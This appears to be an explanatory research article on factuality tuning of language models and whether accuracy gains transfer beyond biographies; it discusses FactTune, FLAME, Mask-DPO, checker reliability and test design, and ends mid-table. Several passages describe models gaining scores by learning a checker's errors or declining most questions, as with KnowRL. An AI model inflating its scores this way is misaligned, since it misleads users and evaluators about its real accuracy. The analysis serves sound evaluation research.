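# Whether factuality tuning gains transfer beyond biography and long-form question answering

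## How factuality tuning works and what transfer means

Factuality tuning trains a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to state fewer falsehoods. The model answers many questions, an automated fact-checker scores the answers for accuracy, and further training makes the more accurate kind of answer more probable. The method is cheap because nobody has to label answers by hand. Most of the early studies trained and tested models on short biographies. Transfer means that an improvement in biographies carries over to other uses, such as answering a hospital's questions about diseases or answering from a company's own documents. Whether gains transfer depends a good deal on what the training rewards.

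### Why ordinary preference training can miss accuracy

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training pushes the model towards answers like the ones they preferred.

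RLHF does not require the preferred answer to be true. A rater can quickly tell whether an answer is thorough and relevant, but checking its accuracy takes far longer. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell et al., 2023) cites an estimate that a professional takes about nine minutes to fact-check one generated biography, and that checking 505 of them costs about $2,000. The model is not penalized for errors the rater misses, and the rater may well prefer an answer because it has an extra paragraph of plausible detail.

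In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) took a version of Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, that had been trained on human-written answers and trained it further on preferences for helpful answers. Its biographies became more than a fifth longer. Correct claims per biography rose from 21.1 to 24.6, but wrong ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0, and the accuracy score fell from 44.7 to 42.3 percent. The model itself judged which answers were better, so the result is only indirect evidence about training on human preferences. Meta's own Llama-2-Chat 70B, which was trained on human comparisons, scored even lower (33.2 percent, with 43.6 wrong claims per biography), though its training also differed in other ways.

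Ordinary preference training has no consistent effect on accuracy, and it sometimes helps. On a mixed set of fact-seeking instructions, the same preference training raised the score from 38.6 to 41.6 percent. Tian and colleagues also found the smaller Llama-2-Chat 7B more accurate on biographies than a supervised model of the same size.

### From one prompt to a set of preference pairs

Factuality tuning keeps the comparisons and replaces the rater with a fact-checking program. Tian and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the prompt "Write a biography of Yo-Yo Ma."

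The model first writes several answers, ten in the study. It picks words at random in proportion to their probability, so the answers make different claims. One sample answer describes the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a flutist, born in Paris in 1951, who recorded with the "violinist" Lang Lang (a pianist). A second model, GPT-3.5, splits the answer into atomic claims, short statements that carry one piece of information each, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951" and "Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace is Paris." The split matters because a sentence can be half right. Here the birthplace is correct but the year is wrong, since Ma was born in 1955.

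FActScore, an automated measure that other researchers had built to evaluate biographies, then compares each claim with a knowledge source, usually Wikipedia. In this pipeline, a small Llama model with extra training in fact-checking classifies each claim as supported or unsupported by the person's Wikipedia article. If the article supports $S$ of an answer's $T$ claims, the answer's score, called its factual precision, is $S/T$.

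The last step is to form preference pairs. Ten answers give 45 possible pairs. In each pair, the answer with the higher score is preferred, and tied pairs are discarded. Pairs can also be built in other ways, as in *EVER* (Kang, Ni and Yao, 2023), where a program checks and corrects the text sentence by sentence as the model writes, and the corrected answer is preferred to the original.

Factual precision doesn't measure how much an answer tells the reader. An answer with five claims, all supported, scores higher than one with 30 claims, 27 of them supported, although the longer answer contains far more true information. For this reason, the original FActScore penalizes answers with fewer than ten claims, but Lin and colleagues report it without that penalty. Comparing published gains therefore requires the number of claims per answer as well as the precision.

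The choice of checker also affects the score. VeriScore, a later measure, extracts only verifiable claims and looks for support in web search results, so it can be used beyond biographies. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) had two annotators label 300 claims and found that VeriScore matched their consensus on 84 percent. Most of its mistakes were rejections of claims the annotators had accepted. Where both annotators agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97 percent of the claims it accepted but only 65 percent of those it rejected, so it tends to understate precision. When the researchers checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about twenty points for the methods that write long answers. A claim missing from the article is marked the same as a false one. Scores from FActScore and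 VeriScore are therefore not directly comparable, and a model trained against either checker learns its errors as well as the facts.

### The training step

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the pairs to adjust the model. Older forms of RLHF first fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then run reinforcement learning against it. DPO needs neither, and minimizes a single loss $\mathcal{L}$ over the stored pairs:

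$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\log\rho(y_w)-\log\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The set $\mathcal{D}$ contains preference pairs, each with a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ under the model in training, which has adjustable weights $\theta$. $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability of the same answer under a frozen copy of the model from before factuality tuning. The ratio of these probabilities, $\rho(y)$, measures how far training has raised or lowered the answer's probability. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to its starting point; larger values allow less drift. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between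 0 and 1, $\log$ is the natural logarithm, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all pairs.

Before training, the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss on every pair is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training doubles the probability of a pair's preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the loss on that pair falls to about 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$.

Two properties of the formula matter for transfer. First, it uses only the order within a pair, so a pair with scores of 0.95 and 0.60 counts as much as one with 0.61 and 0.60. Second, it compares whole answers without marking which claim made an answer lose, so the model learns any regular difference between the accurate and inaccurate answers, such as length or tone, along with the accuracy. The samples of Tian and colleagues show signs of this. GPT-4 rated the tuned Llama-1 model as less conversational than its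 starting model on 77.5 percent of 40 questions.

In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the current model writes a group of answers to a prompt at each training step, so no stored pairs are needed. A reward function scores each answer, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more probable and those that score below it less probable. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) includes a comparison model trained with GRPO on a VeriScore-based reward, and *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses GRPO with a reward computed claim by claim.

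### The FactTune study

Tian and colleagues called their method FactTune. They generated ten short biographies for each of 355 well-known people, using 296 people for training and 59 for testing. For a second task, they used 150 medical conditions for training and 50 for testing, with six questions per condition, such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" They generated six answers to each training question. The two training sets are nearly equal in size, with 13,320 possible pairs of biographies and 13,500 possible pairs of answers before ties are removed. All the people and conditions have Wikipedia pages because FActScore needs an article to check against.

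The study compared two estimates of truthfulness, FActScore and a measure that needs no reference text. For the second, GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "In what year was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1 7B answers it twenty times. The claim's score is the share of answers that match the most common one. If fourteen of the twenty answers are 1955, the score is 0.7, even if the biography gave the year as 1951. A biography therefore scores higher when it covers details on which Llama-1 7B answers consistently, whether or not the biography gets those details right.

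The percentages below are factual precision on people and conditions left out of training. The figures in brackets are the numbers of correct and wrong claims per answer.

| Starting model | Test | Before tuning | FActScore pairs | Confidence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B, supervised | Biographies | 56.8% (13.8 / 12.2) | 81.2% (14.8 / 3.8) | 78.3% (10.6 / 2.9) |
| Llama-1 7B, supervised | Medical | 63.0% (10.8 / 6.3) | 70.7% (10.9 / 4.5) | 64.2% (12.3 / 6.9) |
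| Llama-2 7B, supervised | Biographies | 70.1% (12.2 / 5.2) | 89.5% (17.1 / 2.0) | 84.6% (11.3 / 2.1) |
| Llama-2 7B, supervised | Medical | 63.5% (11.8 / 6.8) | 78.3% (12.5 / 3.5) | 70.4% (11.4 / 4.8) |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | Biographies | 74.8% (19.0 / 6.4) | 83.1% (19.9 / 4.1) | 81.2% (20.9 / 4.8) |
| Llama-2-Chat 7B | Medical | 63.6% (9.6 / 5.5) | 68.2% (9.4 / 5.3) | 64.5% (10.3 / 5.7) |

Tuning on FActScore pairs raised precision in every case, and the number of correct claims mostly held steady or rose. With confidence pairs, the supervised models made fewer correct claims on biographies, and the gain on medical questions was sometimes about one point. The study's headline result, error rates 58 and 40 percent lower than those of Llama-2-Chat, needs some care because the tuned model started from plain Llama-2. Most people would want to tune a chat model, and when the team tuned Llama-2-Chat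 itself, its error rate fell by a third on biographies and by an eighth on medical questions.

The 2023 preprint did not test transfer between the two tasks, but the conference version did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2024) enlarged the data to 463 people and 295 medical conditions, trained Llama-2-Chat 7B on one task and tested it on the other. Biography precision rose from 77.4 percent to 79.6 after medical training, compared with 82.1 after biography training. Medical precision rose from 61.9 percent to 63.5 after biography training, compared with 66.7 after medical training. Between a third and a half of the in-domain gain therefore transferred. These differences are small, were measured on only 125 people and 100 questions, and have no confidence intervals. DOLA, which changes how the model picks its words without any tuning, raised the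 same chat model's biography precision to 79.3 percent. On medical questions, the number of wrong claims per answer barely changed (6.69 to 6.66), and precision rose because the answers contained more correct claims.

The larger data also changed one in-domain result. Llama-1's biography gain shrank from 24 points to 12, because the starting model scored higher on the new test, at 69.6 percent, while the tuned model again scored 81.2. Llama-2's gain stayed at 19. FActScore served as both the reward and the test, but human ratings give some independent support for the direction of these results. Paid raters checked 25 answers per model against Wikipedia. They scored Llama-1's biographies at 58.2 percent before tuning and 84.6 after, and its medical answers at 66.2 before and 83.8 after. The medical gain was 18 points in their ratings and 27 on FActScore.

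Amatya and colleagues later retrained five factuality methods and did not fully reproduce any of the published results. FactTune was not one of the five, and the closest thing to an independent rerun of it is a small experiment that another team ran for its own purposes.

### Whose answers should the model prefer?

Lin and colleagues began their work on *FLAME*, a method for building accuracy into general chatbot training, with a pilot on Llama-2 7B to find out where the preferred answers should come from. A model writes more accurate biographies with retrieved documents in its prompt than from memory, so the biographies it writes with documents seem like better training data.

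They generated ten biographies for each of 495 people, once with documents and once without, and tested the trained models on 183 other people. Only the model in the second row had documents at test time.

| Llama-2 7B | FActScore | Correct / wrong claims per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained model | 39.1 | 14.4 / 22.0 |
| Pre-trained model with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 / 15.9 |
| Supervised, on its own biographies | 37.9 | 13.4 / 21.8 |
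| Supervised, on biographies written with documents | 35.7 | 13.5 / 23.7 |
| DPO, own biographies, FActScore picks the preferred one | 41.6 | 15.4 / 20.7 |
| DPO, biographies with documents preferred to those without | 23.5 | 12.7 / 34.9 |

Teaching the model to prefer the more accurate biographies made it much less accurate. Lin and colleagues say the likely reason is that the retrieved documents introduced information the model had never learned. Suppose a biography includes an obscure painter's exact birth date, taken from a retrieved page. Training on that biography makes the model more likely to state exact birth dates for obscure painters, and without a retrieved page, it guesses them. The claim counts fit this explanation. The badly tuned model made about 48 claims per biography, compared with 36 for the well-tuned one, and nearly all the extra claims were wrong.

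However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of unfamiliar information, because the two runs also used different rules to choose the preferred answer. The 41.6 run used FActScore for every pair. The 23.5 run always preferred the biography written from documents, so any habit of those biographies, such as including more dates, counted as preferable whether or not it went with accuracy. Ranking the document-based biographies against one another by FActScore would have separated the two explanations, but the pilot has no such run. The supervised rows, which involve no pairs, show a difference in the same direction, but of only 2.2 points. I conclude only that pairs from the model's own answers are the safer choice, and that unfamiliar information is a plausible part of the reason.

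The successful result was a gain of 3.7 points, compared with the 19 points Tian and colleagues gained on Llama-2 7B with much the same recipe. The two experiments used different checkers, supervised models and sets of people. The FactTune set consists of well-known individuals, while the pilot sampled evenly across nationalities, professions and degrees of rarity.

### Five kinds of transfer

A test is in-domain when its prompts resemble those used in training, and out-of-domain when they differ in subject, form or setting. The out-of-domain label covers changes that are largely unrelated to each other.

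The smallest step in transfer is to a new entity in the same task, such as a biography of someone not in the training set. The main results of FactTune and of the FLAME pilot are all of this kind. Success shows that the model has not merely memorized the preferred answers. But most biographies cover birth, schooling, career and prizes, so a model could improve by learning which of these details it tends to get wrong and omitting them. That habit would help with any new biography but not with a medical question, such as one about strokes.

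A habit specific to the training subject no longer helps when the subject changes, even if the task is still to write a paragraph of facts. To do better on the new subject, the model needs something more general, such as a tendency to leave out whatever it has learned poorly. Tian and colleagues started from the idea that models have internal signals of the limits of their knowledge, which training could use. The partial gains in their cross-task test would be expected if FactTune taught some of that general caution and some task-specific tricks.

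Even general caution may not be enough when the form of the question changes. When writing a paragraph, the model can leave out a doubtful claim and write about something else. When asked "In what year was she born?", it must either answer or abstain (decline or say that it does not know), and a reward for precision in paragraphs gives it little practice in abstaining. To respond accurately to a question with a false premise, the model must instead reject the question.

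A new setting changes the text that comes before the answer. A reasoning model first writes a long chain of thought, and an error there can spread into the answer. In a conversation, the model's own earlier mistakes become part of the prompt. The training described above is closed-book, meaning that the model answers from what it has learned, without documents. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system fetches documents and places them in the prompt, is perhaps the furthest from this training. A model that has learned to avoid unfamiliar facts might leave out the facts that the documents supply.

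Persistence through later training is separate from all of these, because the model changes while the test prompts can stay the same. Developers usually keep training a model after factuality tuning, and a later round of training for helpfulness could bring back the long, error-prone answers that such training produced in Llama-2 70B.

Success at one of these steps does not imply success at the next, and there is already evidence of a gap between the first and the wider ones. *Beyond Under-Alignment* evaluated models tuned with several preference-learning algorithms and found that their factuality on out-of-domain datasets either rose very little or fell. It also notes that earlier work had evaluated mostly in-domain.

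## Designing a test that can show transfer

A test of transfer compares the same model before and after factuality tuning, on prompts unlike those in its training data. If the score rises, the model may have become more accurate on these prompts, but it may also be writing shorter answers or declining more questions, or the checker may be less reliable outside biographies. The test needs to be designed to distinguish these causes.

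### The starting model and the distance

The gain is the tuned model's score minus the score of the model that went into factuality tuning. Many methods start with supervised fine-tuning, which also changes the model, so the baseline has to be measured after that stage. Amatya and colleagues retrained FactGRPO, a reinforcement-learning method, on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Accuracy fell from 41.6 percent to 23.1 percent on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that test whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The supervised stage alone had lowered it to 23.6 percent, so the factuality reward accounts for about half a point of the 18.5-point loss.

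The test also needs to measure the gain in the original domain. If tuning didn't improve biographies, a flat result on medical questions is no evidence about transfer, because there was no gain to transfer. It also helps to include a third model tuned directly on the new subject, which shows how large a gain was possible there. The cross-task test by Tian and colleagues included one.

A transfer test is easiest to interpret when it differs from the training data in one respect at a time. Moving from biographies to questions such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?" changes both the subject and the form, so either could explain a failure. The test sets in *Beyond Under-Alignment* separate the two better. The training prompts are all requests for biographies of famous people. One test set contains short questions about particular entities, such as "What languages did Mila Kunis speak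 as a child?", which can keep the celebrity and change only the form. Another contains requests for open-ended explanations, for example of the company Hypermarcas, which change the subject and keep the long answer. A full design would test both long and short answers about both people and diseases, and would exclude every entity that appears in the training data.

### What a higher precision score can hide

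In *Mask-DPO*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions about many topics, using a variant of DPO that ignores wrong sentences in preferred answers and correct ones in rejected answers. They then tested it on 183 biographies, a task it had not been trained on. They also applied FactTune to the same starting model. The last column below is computed from the claim counts.

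| Llama-3.1-8B | Correct claims per biography | Wrong claims per biography | Published score | Correct ÷ all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 16.83 | 31.57 | 30.29% | 34.8% |
| FactTune | 15.93 | 23.97 | 37.97% | 39.9% |
| Mask-DPO | 12.16 | 15.24 | 39.39% | 44.4% |

Mask-DPO raised the published score by 9.1 points, but the model became more accurate mainly by writing less. Its biographies contain about 27 claims, down from 48 for the starting model, with 52 percent fewer wrong claims and 28 percent fewer correct ones.

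Mask-DPO still cut selectively, removing 3.5 wrong claims for every correct one. Random deletion would have removed about 1.9 and left precision unchanged. The trade is worthwhile if a wrong claim does more than about 0.29 times as much harm as a correct claim does good, which is surely true of a drug dose and perhaps not of a list of film credits. Mask-DPO scores 1.4 points higher than FactTune, but the comparison is less favorable to it than the published scores suggest, because FactTune removed a quarter of the wrong claims and only 5 percent of the correct ones.

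The last two columns differ by several points, probably because of the order of averaging. A program can compute each answer's precision and then average over answers, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) specifies for its results, or it can pool all the claims and divide once. Suppose one biography has 20 correct claims out of 40 and another has 1 out of 10. Averaging the two precisions, 50 and 10 percent, gives 30 percent, while pooling gives 21 out of 50, or 42 percent. Pooling gives more weight to long answers, so the gap suggests that the longer biographies were more accurate, perhaps because the model writes more about people it knows well. FActScore's penalty for short answers, if applied, would also lower the published figure. The choice hardly affects the gain here (9.1 points or 9.6), but a reader who pools one study's counts and compares the result with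 another study's average could find a difference of four or five points unrelated to the models.

### Abstention

Declining to answer is the extreme form of writing less. For example, a model might attempt all of 100 short questions and get 40 right. After tuning, it declines 50 of them, of which it would have got 10 right and 40 wrong. Its precision rises from 40 percent to 60 percent, with 30 right answers out of 50 attempts, but it has learned no new facts. It gives 40 fewer wrong answers and ten fewer correct ones. That could well be an improvement, but the precision figure alone doesn't show the loss of correct answers.

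Published scores can hide much worse trade-offs. KnowRL is a reinforcement-learning method whose developers leave declined questions out of the accuracy score. When Amatya and colleagues ran the released model on 500 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, they reproduced the published improvement, with accuracy rising from 2.00 percent to 5.71 percent. But the share of questions the model declined also rose, from 10.2 percent to 93.0 percent, and the number it answered correctly fell from nine to two.

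Long answers raise a similar problem. A biography that consists only of "I have no information about this person" contains no claims, so its precision is zero divided by zero. Amatya and colleagues score such an answer as zero. Training with the FAITH method had reduced most answers to about a word, and precision on general fact-seeking instructions was 10.1 percent under that rule but 78.1 percent when answers without claims were excluded. A test of transfer should report the numbers of correct, wrong and declined answers separately and state how it scores answers without claims.

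### Measures that reward coverage

The most common way to put precision and detail into one number is F1 at K. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, took it over from SAFE, a checker published the same year with LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics. For an answer with $T$ claims, $S$ of them supported,

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\!\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}.$$

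$P$ is factual precision. $R_K$ approximates recall, the share of a complete answer's facts that the response includes, by assuming that $K$ supported claims make an answer complete. $F_1@K$ is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low, and an answer with no supported claims scores zero. When $S$ is at most $K$, the formula reduces to $2S/(T+K)$, so a model can't raise its score much by deleting correct claims along with wrong ones.

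The result depends on $K$. Applied to the average claim counts in the table above, the short formula gives these values:

| Llama-3.1-8B | F1 at 20 | F1 at 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 49.2 | 38.1 |
| FactTune | 53.2 | 39.9 |
| Mask-DPO | 51.3 | 36.1 |

Mask-DPO scores higher than its starting model if 20 correct claims count as a complete biography but lower if the standard is 40, with the order switching at about 27. FactTune scores higher than both at 20 and 40. These figures are only a guide, because a proper calculation would score each biography and then average the scores, but they show that a nine-point gain in precision can coincide with no gain on a measure that counts coverage.

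Researchers have not agreed on how to choose $K$. Song and colleagues set it for each kind of prompt at the median number of claims extracted from all the models' answers, which gave 26 for biographies, 32 for LongFact and 11 for ordinary chatbot requests. *Only Say What You Know* uses the median number of supported claims, which gives a lower $K$. Under either rule, $K$ depends on which models are compared. Amatya and colleagues scored one fixed set of biographies at 0.442 with $K=5$ and 0.331 with $K=29$, using values of $K$ that came from pools of models in their own study. Adding one more run to the pool raised $K$ for biographies from 20 to 23, and the study's only significant improvement that wasn't an artifact of very short answers disappeared. Experimenters should fix $K$ before they see the results, or report scores for several values.

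*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) avoids the problem by reporting precision and the number of supported claims side by side, on the grounds that a global $K$ doesn't reflect how many claims an answer should have. That seems better, since readers can weigh the two themselves. F1 at K also favours long answers even where a short one would do, as Song and colleagues point out. And once an answer has $K$ supported claims, additional ones don't increase recall, which is why *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) reports verbosity separately.

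None of these counts measures whether the claims are relevant. A biography can contain many supported claims about its subject's home town and omit what made her famous. When Amatya and colleagues used a language model to remove irrelevant claims, precision for every method that writes long answers fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general fact-seeking instructions. Two human annotators thought the filter removed too much, so the true drops are smaller. The larger drop outside biographies matters for transfer because a model can appear to maintain its precision on a new topic by adding safe but irrelevant claims.

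A checklist of key points measures relevance directly. For the stroke question, it might list weakness on one side of the body, a drooping face, slurred speech and sudden confusion. An answer that mentions three of the four covers 75 percent, no matter how many other true statements it contains. *Beyond Precision* (2026) automates this by retrieving documents for each question, extracting facts from them as a reference list, and measuring how much of the list an answer covers. Deciding what belongs on the list is still subjective, and Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, give this as a reason to measure only precision. The subjectivity matters less when comparing one model before and after tuning, because both versions are scored against the same list and an odd choice of key points affects them about equally.

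### Controls for length and for the checker

Since shorter answers tend to be more precise, a test needs to compare the tuned model with a version of the starting model that writes equally short answers. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) found that precision declines as answers grow longer, mainly because the model runs out of facts it knows and less because early errors lead to later ones. A model that stops sooner would then gain precision without any training. For the Mask-DPO experiment, the length-matched baseline would be the untuned Llama asked to write biographies of about 27 claims. If its precision also reached 44 percent, the tuning would have taught the model only to write shorter answers. The published comparison doesn't include this baseline.

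A stricter baseline removes the claims in which the starting model has the least confidence. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a suitable filter in *Factuality on Demand*, though they built it to produce training data. The model writes a biography, GPT-4 splits it into claims, and the first model scores each claim by the probability it assigns to "True" when asked whether the claim is true or false. A program then deletes the lowest-scoring claims, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a paragraph. An experimenter could use this filter to cut the starting model's answers to the length of the tuned model's. If the tuned model's answers are only as accurate as the filtered ones, tuning has removed the need for a filter but has not improved accuracy beyond what the starting model's own confidence could achieve.

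Simply asking a model to be accurate is too weak a control. When Gong and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to include only information it was 90 percent confident in, 3.8 percent of its biographies had at least 90 percent precision, compared with 5.5 percent without the request. After training on the filtered examples, the share was 12.6 percent.

Since a tuned model also learns its checker's errors, the checker used in training shouldn't be the only one used to evaluate the result. Gu and colleagues selected their preference pairs with ANAH-v2, a program that labels sentences as correct or hallucinated, and repeated the in-domain test with FActScore. The in-domain score rose by 28.3 points under ANAH-v2 but only 6.1 under FActScore. On biographies, which they measured with FActScore alone, the gain was 9.1 points. The biography gain is therefore about a third of the in-domain gain measured by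 ANAH-v2, but one and a half times the gain measured by FActScore. Only the FActScore comparison uses the same checker on both sides, and even that is rough, because the two kinds of prompt leave different room for improvement.

Changing only the language model inside a checker makes the final evaluation less independent of the training reward than changing the whole checker would. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, a small Llama model computes the training reward and the stronger GPT-4o does the final evaluation. This keeps errors specific to the small model out of the final evaluation. But both steps follow the VeriScore procedure, so a gap in the search results can cause errors in both.

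### How reliable checkers are outside biographies

Automatic checkers give only rough scores for individual biographies, even in the easiest case, where the subjects have Wikipedia pages. Liu and colleagues compared three checkers, each run with five different language models, with human labels on 157 biographies written by ChatGPT. Automatic and human scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.91, and the average error on a single biography was 8 to 10 points. These errors partly cancel over a large test, unless they run in one direction.

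Outside biography, the main difficulty is missing evidence. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with web search results. The claims came from answers to many kinds of prompts, including history questions, simple explanations and continuations of non-fiction books. The search results supported 55 percent of the claims, contradicted 2.8 percent and were inconclusive for the remaining 42 percent, which VeriScore counts as unsupported. One unsupported claim was that Japanese people encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which may be true, but no search snippet confirmed it. A low score outside biography can therefore mean that a model states many falsehoods or that its claims are hard to confirm by search. Claims in everyday explanations are also longer, averaging twelve words compared with seven in biographies, and a checker must find support for every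 part. A tuned model that moved towards blander, better documented statements would gain precision on such a test without stating fewer falsehoods.

*DeepFact* (2026) describes similar failures in a checker built for research reports. The checker can miss decisive evidence because its search was incomplete, or fail on a specialized detail inside a longer sentence. Checkers also make errors in the other direction. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found that the checker sometimes accepted a statement with several parts when it had evidence for only some of them, or relied on outdated pages.

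Splitting answers into claims seems to cause fewer problems, at least for text about well-defined entities. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two of the researchers inspected 410 claims from 15 answers about people, science and geography. All but one matched the original text, 397 made sense on their own, and three claims were missing. The sample is small, and people also find it hard to count missing claims. When two annotators did so for *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), their counts correlated at only 0.58. A rare error can still matter if it favours the model. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes a splitting program that changes the birth date of the actor Lanny Flaherty, so the checker approves a date the answer never gave.

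The score also depends on how finely the program splits text into claims. Liu and colleagues use the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments." VeriScore keeps it as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. RefChecker, another checker, splits it into three, and the same mistake makes only one of them unsupported. Subjects with many dates, doses or conditions will look worse under VeriScore's rule.

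Ambiguous names cause a different error. An answer can merge two people called John Smith, and a checker that searches for each claim separately may find support for all of them, even though the biography describes no real person. Amatya and colleagues instructed their annotators to ignore evidence about a namesake, and a measure called D-FActScore is designed for such answers. None of the studies above measures how often this happens outside biography, where product, drug and place names could cause the same confusion.

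Short answers don't need to be split up, but another program still has to grade them. When Amatya and colleagues regraded TruthfulQA answers with a different language model, up to a third of the labels changed, although the two large drops in accuracy remained. Some tests use general judges of answer quality to confirm that tuned answers are still helpful, but the performance of these judges also varies by task. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such judges can identify the best of four long answers. GPT-4.1 agreed with the benchmark's label on 80.5 percent of chat prompts and 58.0 percent of open questions. A small specialized judge agreed on 87.5 percent of open questions and 57.3 percent of prompts where the answer had to draw on supplied documents. Other language models produced the labels, so these figures measure agreement between programs more than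 accuracy.

Human spot checks are therefore necessary in each new domain. Amatya and colleagues offer a workable method. They drew 50 claims from each model, at most one per answer, with equal numbers that the checker had accepted and rejected, and hid its verdicts from the annotators. Sampling equal numbers reveals both kinds of error, but the results need reweighting before they apply to all claims. In this audit, the checker was right about 97 percent of the claims it accepted and 65 percent of those it rejected. If those rates held for every model, a measured precision of 30 percent would correspond to about 54 percent by human judgement, and 40 percent to about 60, so a measured gain of ten points would be a real gain of about six. The problem is worse if the rates differ between the starting and the tuned model, because the checker can then create a false gain or hide a real one. The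 spot check therefore has to cover both models, with enough claims from each to compare the checker's error rates.

### How many prompts, and how to compare them

*Beyond Under-Alignment* tests biographies with 44 prompts and false premises with 986 short questions. For questions marked right or wrong, the standard error of the accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. With 83 percent correct on 986 questions, it is

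$$\sqrt{\frac{0.83\times 0.17}{986}}\approx 0.012,$$

or 1.2 points, which gives a 95 percent interval of about 2.3 points on either side. If two models had each answered a separate set of this size, a difference of less than about 3.3 points could easily be chance.

The 44 biographies give a much less certain estimate. Suppose precision varies between biographies with a standard deviation of 20 points, a plausible figure when some subjects are famous and others obscure. The standard error is then $20/\sqrt{44}$, or 3.0 points, and the interval extends about 6 points either way. Matching the short questions' standard error of 1.2 points would take about 280 biographies. The proper unit is the biography, not the claim, because claims about one person aren't independent. A model that confuses a politician with his father will get a dozen of them wrong at once. At 40 claims each, the 44 biographies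 contain 1,760 claims, and applying the formula for right and wrong answers to them would understate the standard error, giving about 1.2 points at 50 percent precision.

Pairing recovers some of the lost precision. Both models answer the same prompts, and the analysis uses only the differences between their results on each prompt. Suppose that after tuning, a model gets right 20 of the 986 questions it previously got wrong, gets wrong 40 it previously got right, and does as before on the rest. Accuracy has fallen by two points, which the unpaired comparison couldn't distinguish from chance. But the standard error of the paired difference is only 0.8 points, so the fall is very likely real.

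The scoring has to be paired as well, because a checker can score the same model differently from one run to the next. Amatya and colleagues scored one unchanged model twice on 64 prompts and got a difference of 1.5 points, with an interval from −2.1 to +5.0. Their first estimate of the gain from another method, FactAlign, was 2.7 points, well within that range. When they scored the starting and tuned models together on 190 prompts, in one session and with the same search system, the gain was again 2.7 points, but with a narrower interval, from +1.3 to +4.2. Scores from different publications are far less comparable, since even the version of a benchmark matters. Using a version of LongFact that Amatya and colleagues generated in 2026 changed an unchanged model's score by about 19 points.

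The way the model picks its words must also match. Gu and colleagues measured an in-domain gain of 28.3 points when the model always chose the most probable next word, and 22.9 points when it sampled from the 40 most probable. They also averaged five runs for the tuned model but ran the starting model only once.

Testing many combinations produces some gains by luck. *Beyond Under-Alignment* trains two models with five algorithms and tests each on four sets of prompts, which makes 40 comparisons. If tuning had no effect, about two of them would still pass the usual 5 percent threshold, so an analysis of that size needs a stricter threshold. Testing more prompts doesn't account for variation between training runs, which can differ even with identical data and settings. Amatya and colleagues trained each method once, so their intervals describe only those models. Showing that a method transfers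 reliably requires repeating the training.

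## New subjects: medicine, film plots and encyclopedic topics

The cross-task test by Tian and colleagues used two subjects and one model. Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, ran a wider test on biographies, plots of books and films, and explanations of medical terms. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-2-7B-Chat on each subject in turn and tested them on the other two. Factual precision rose in 22 of the 24 cross-subject results, but the answers usually became much shorter as well.

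The method is supervised fine-tuning on filtered text, so it is not factuality tuning in the strict sense, which needs preference pairs or a reward. But it has the same aim and uses the same kind of automated checker.

### Training on the model's own filtered text

The training text comes from the model itself, which writes ten answers about each person, title or medical term. A program splits the answers into atomic claims, a filter removes some of them, and another model joins the rest into a paragraph. If no claims remain, the training example becomes a refusal, such as an apology for not knowing much about the person.

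Newman and colleagues compared two main filters. The external filter uses MiniCheck, a small fact-checking model, and keeps the claims that the subject's Wikipedia article supports. The internal filter uses a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's hidden states (the numbers it computes while processing a text) and predicts whether a claim is supported. The probe also depends on outside evidence, because the researchers trained it on MiniCheck's labels for a separate set of entities. As a control, a random filter keeps claims regardless of accuracy. All the filters keep the same number of claims per example, so differences in their results shouldn't come from the length of the training text.

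The table shows factual precision in percent, again judged by MiniCheck against Wikipedia. The three middle columns are for models trained on probe-filtered text, and the last is for models trained on randomly filtered text about the same subject as the test.

| Model | Tested on | Untuned | Trained on biographies | Trained on plots | Trained on medical terms | Random filter, same subject |
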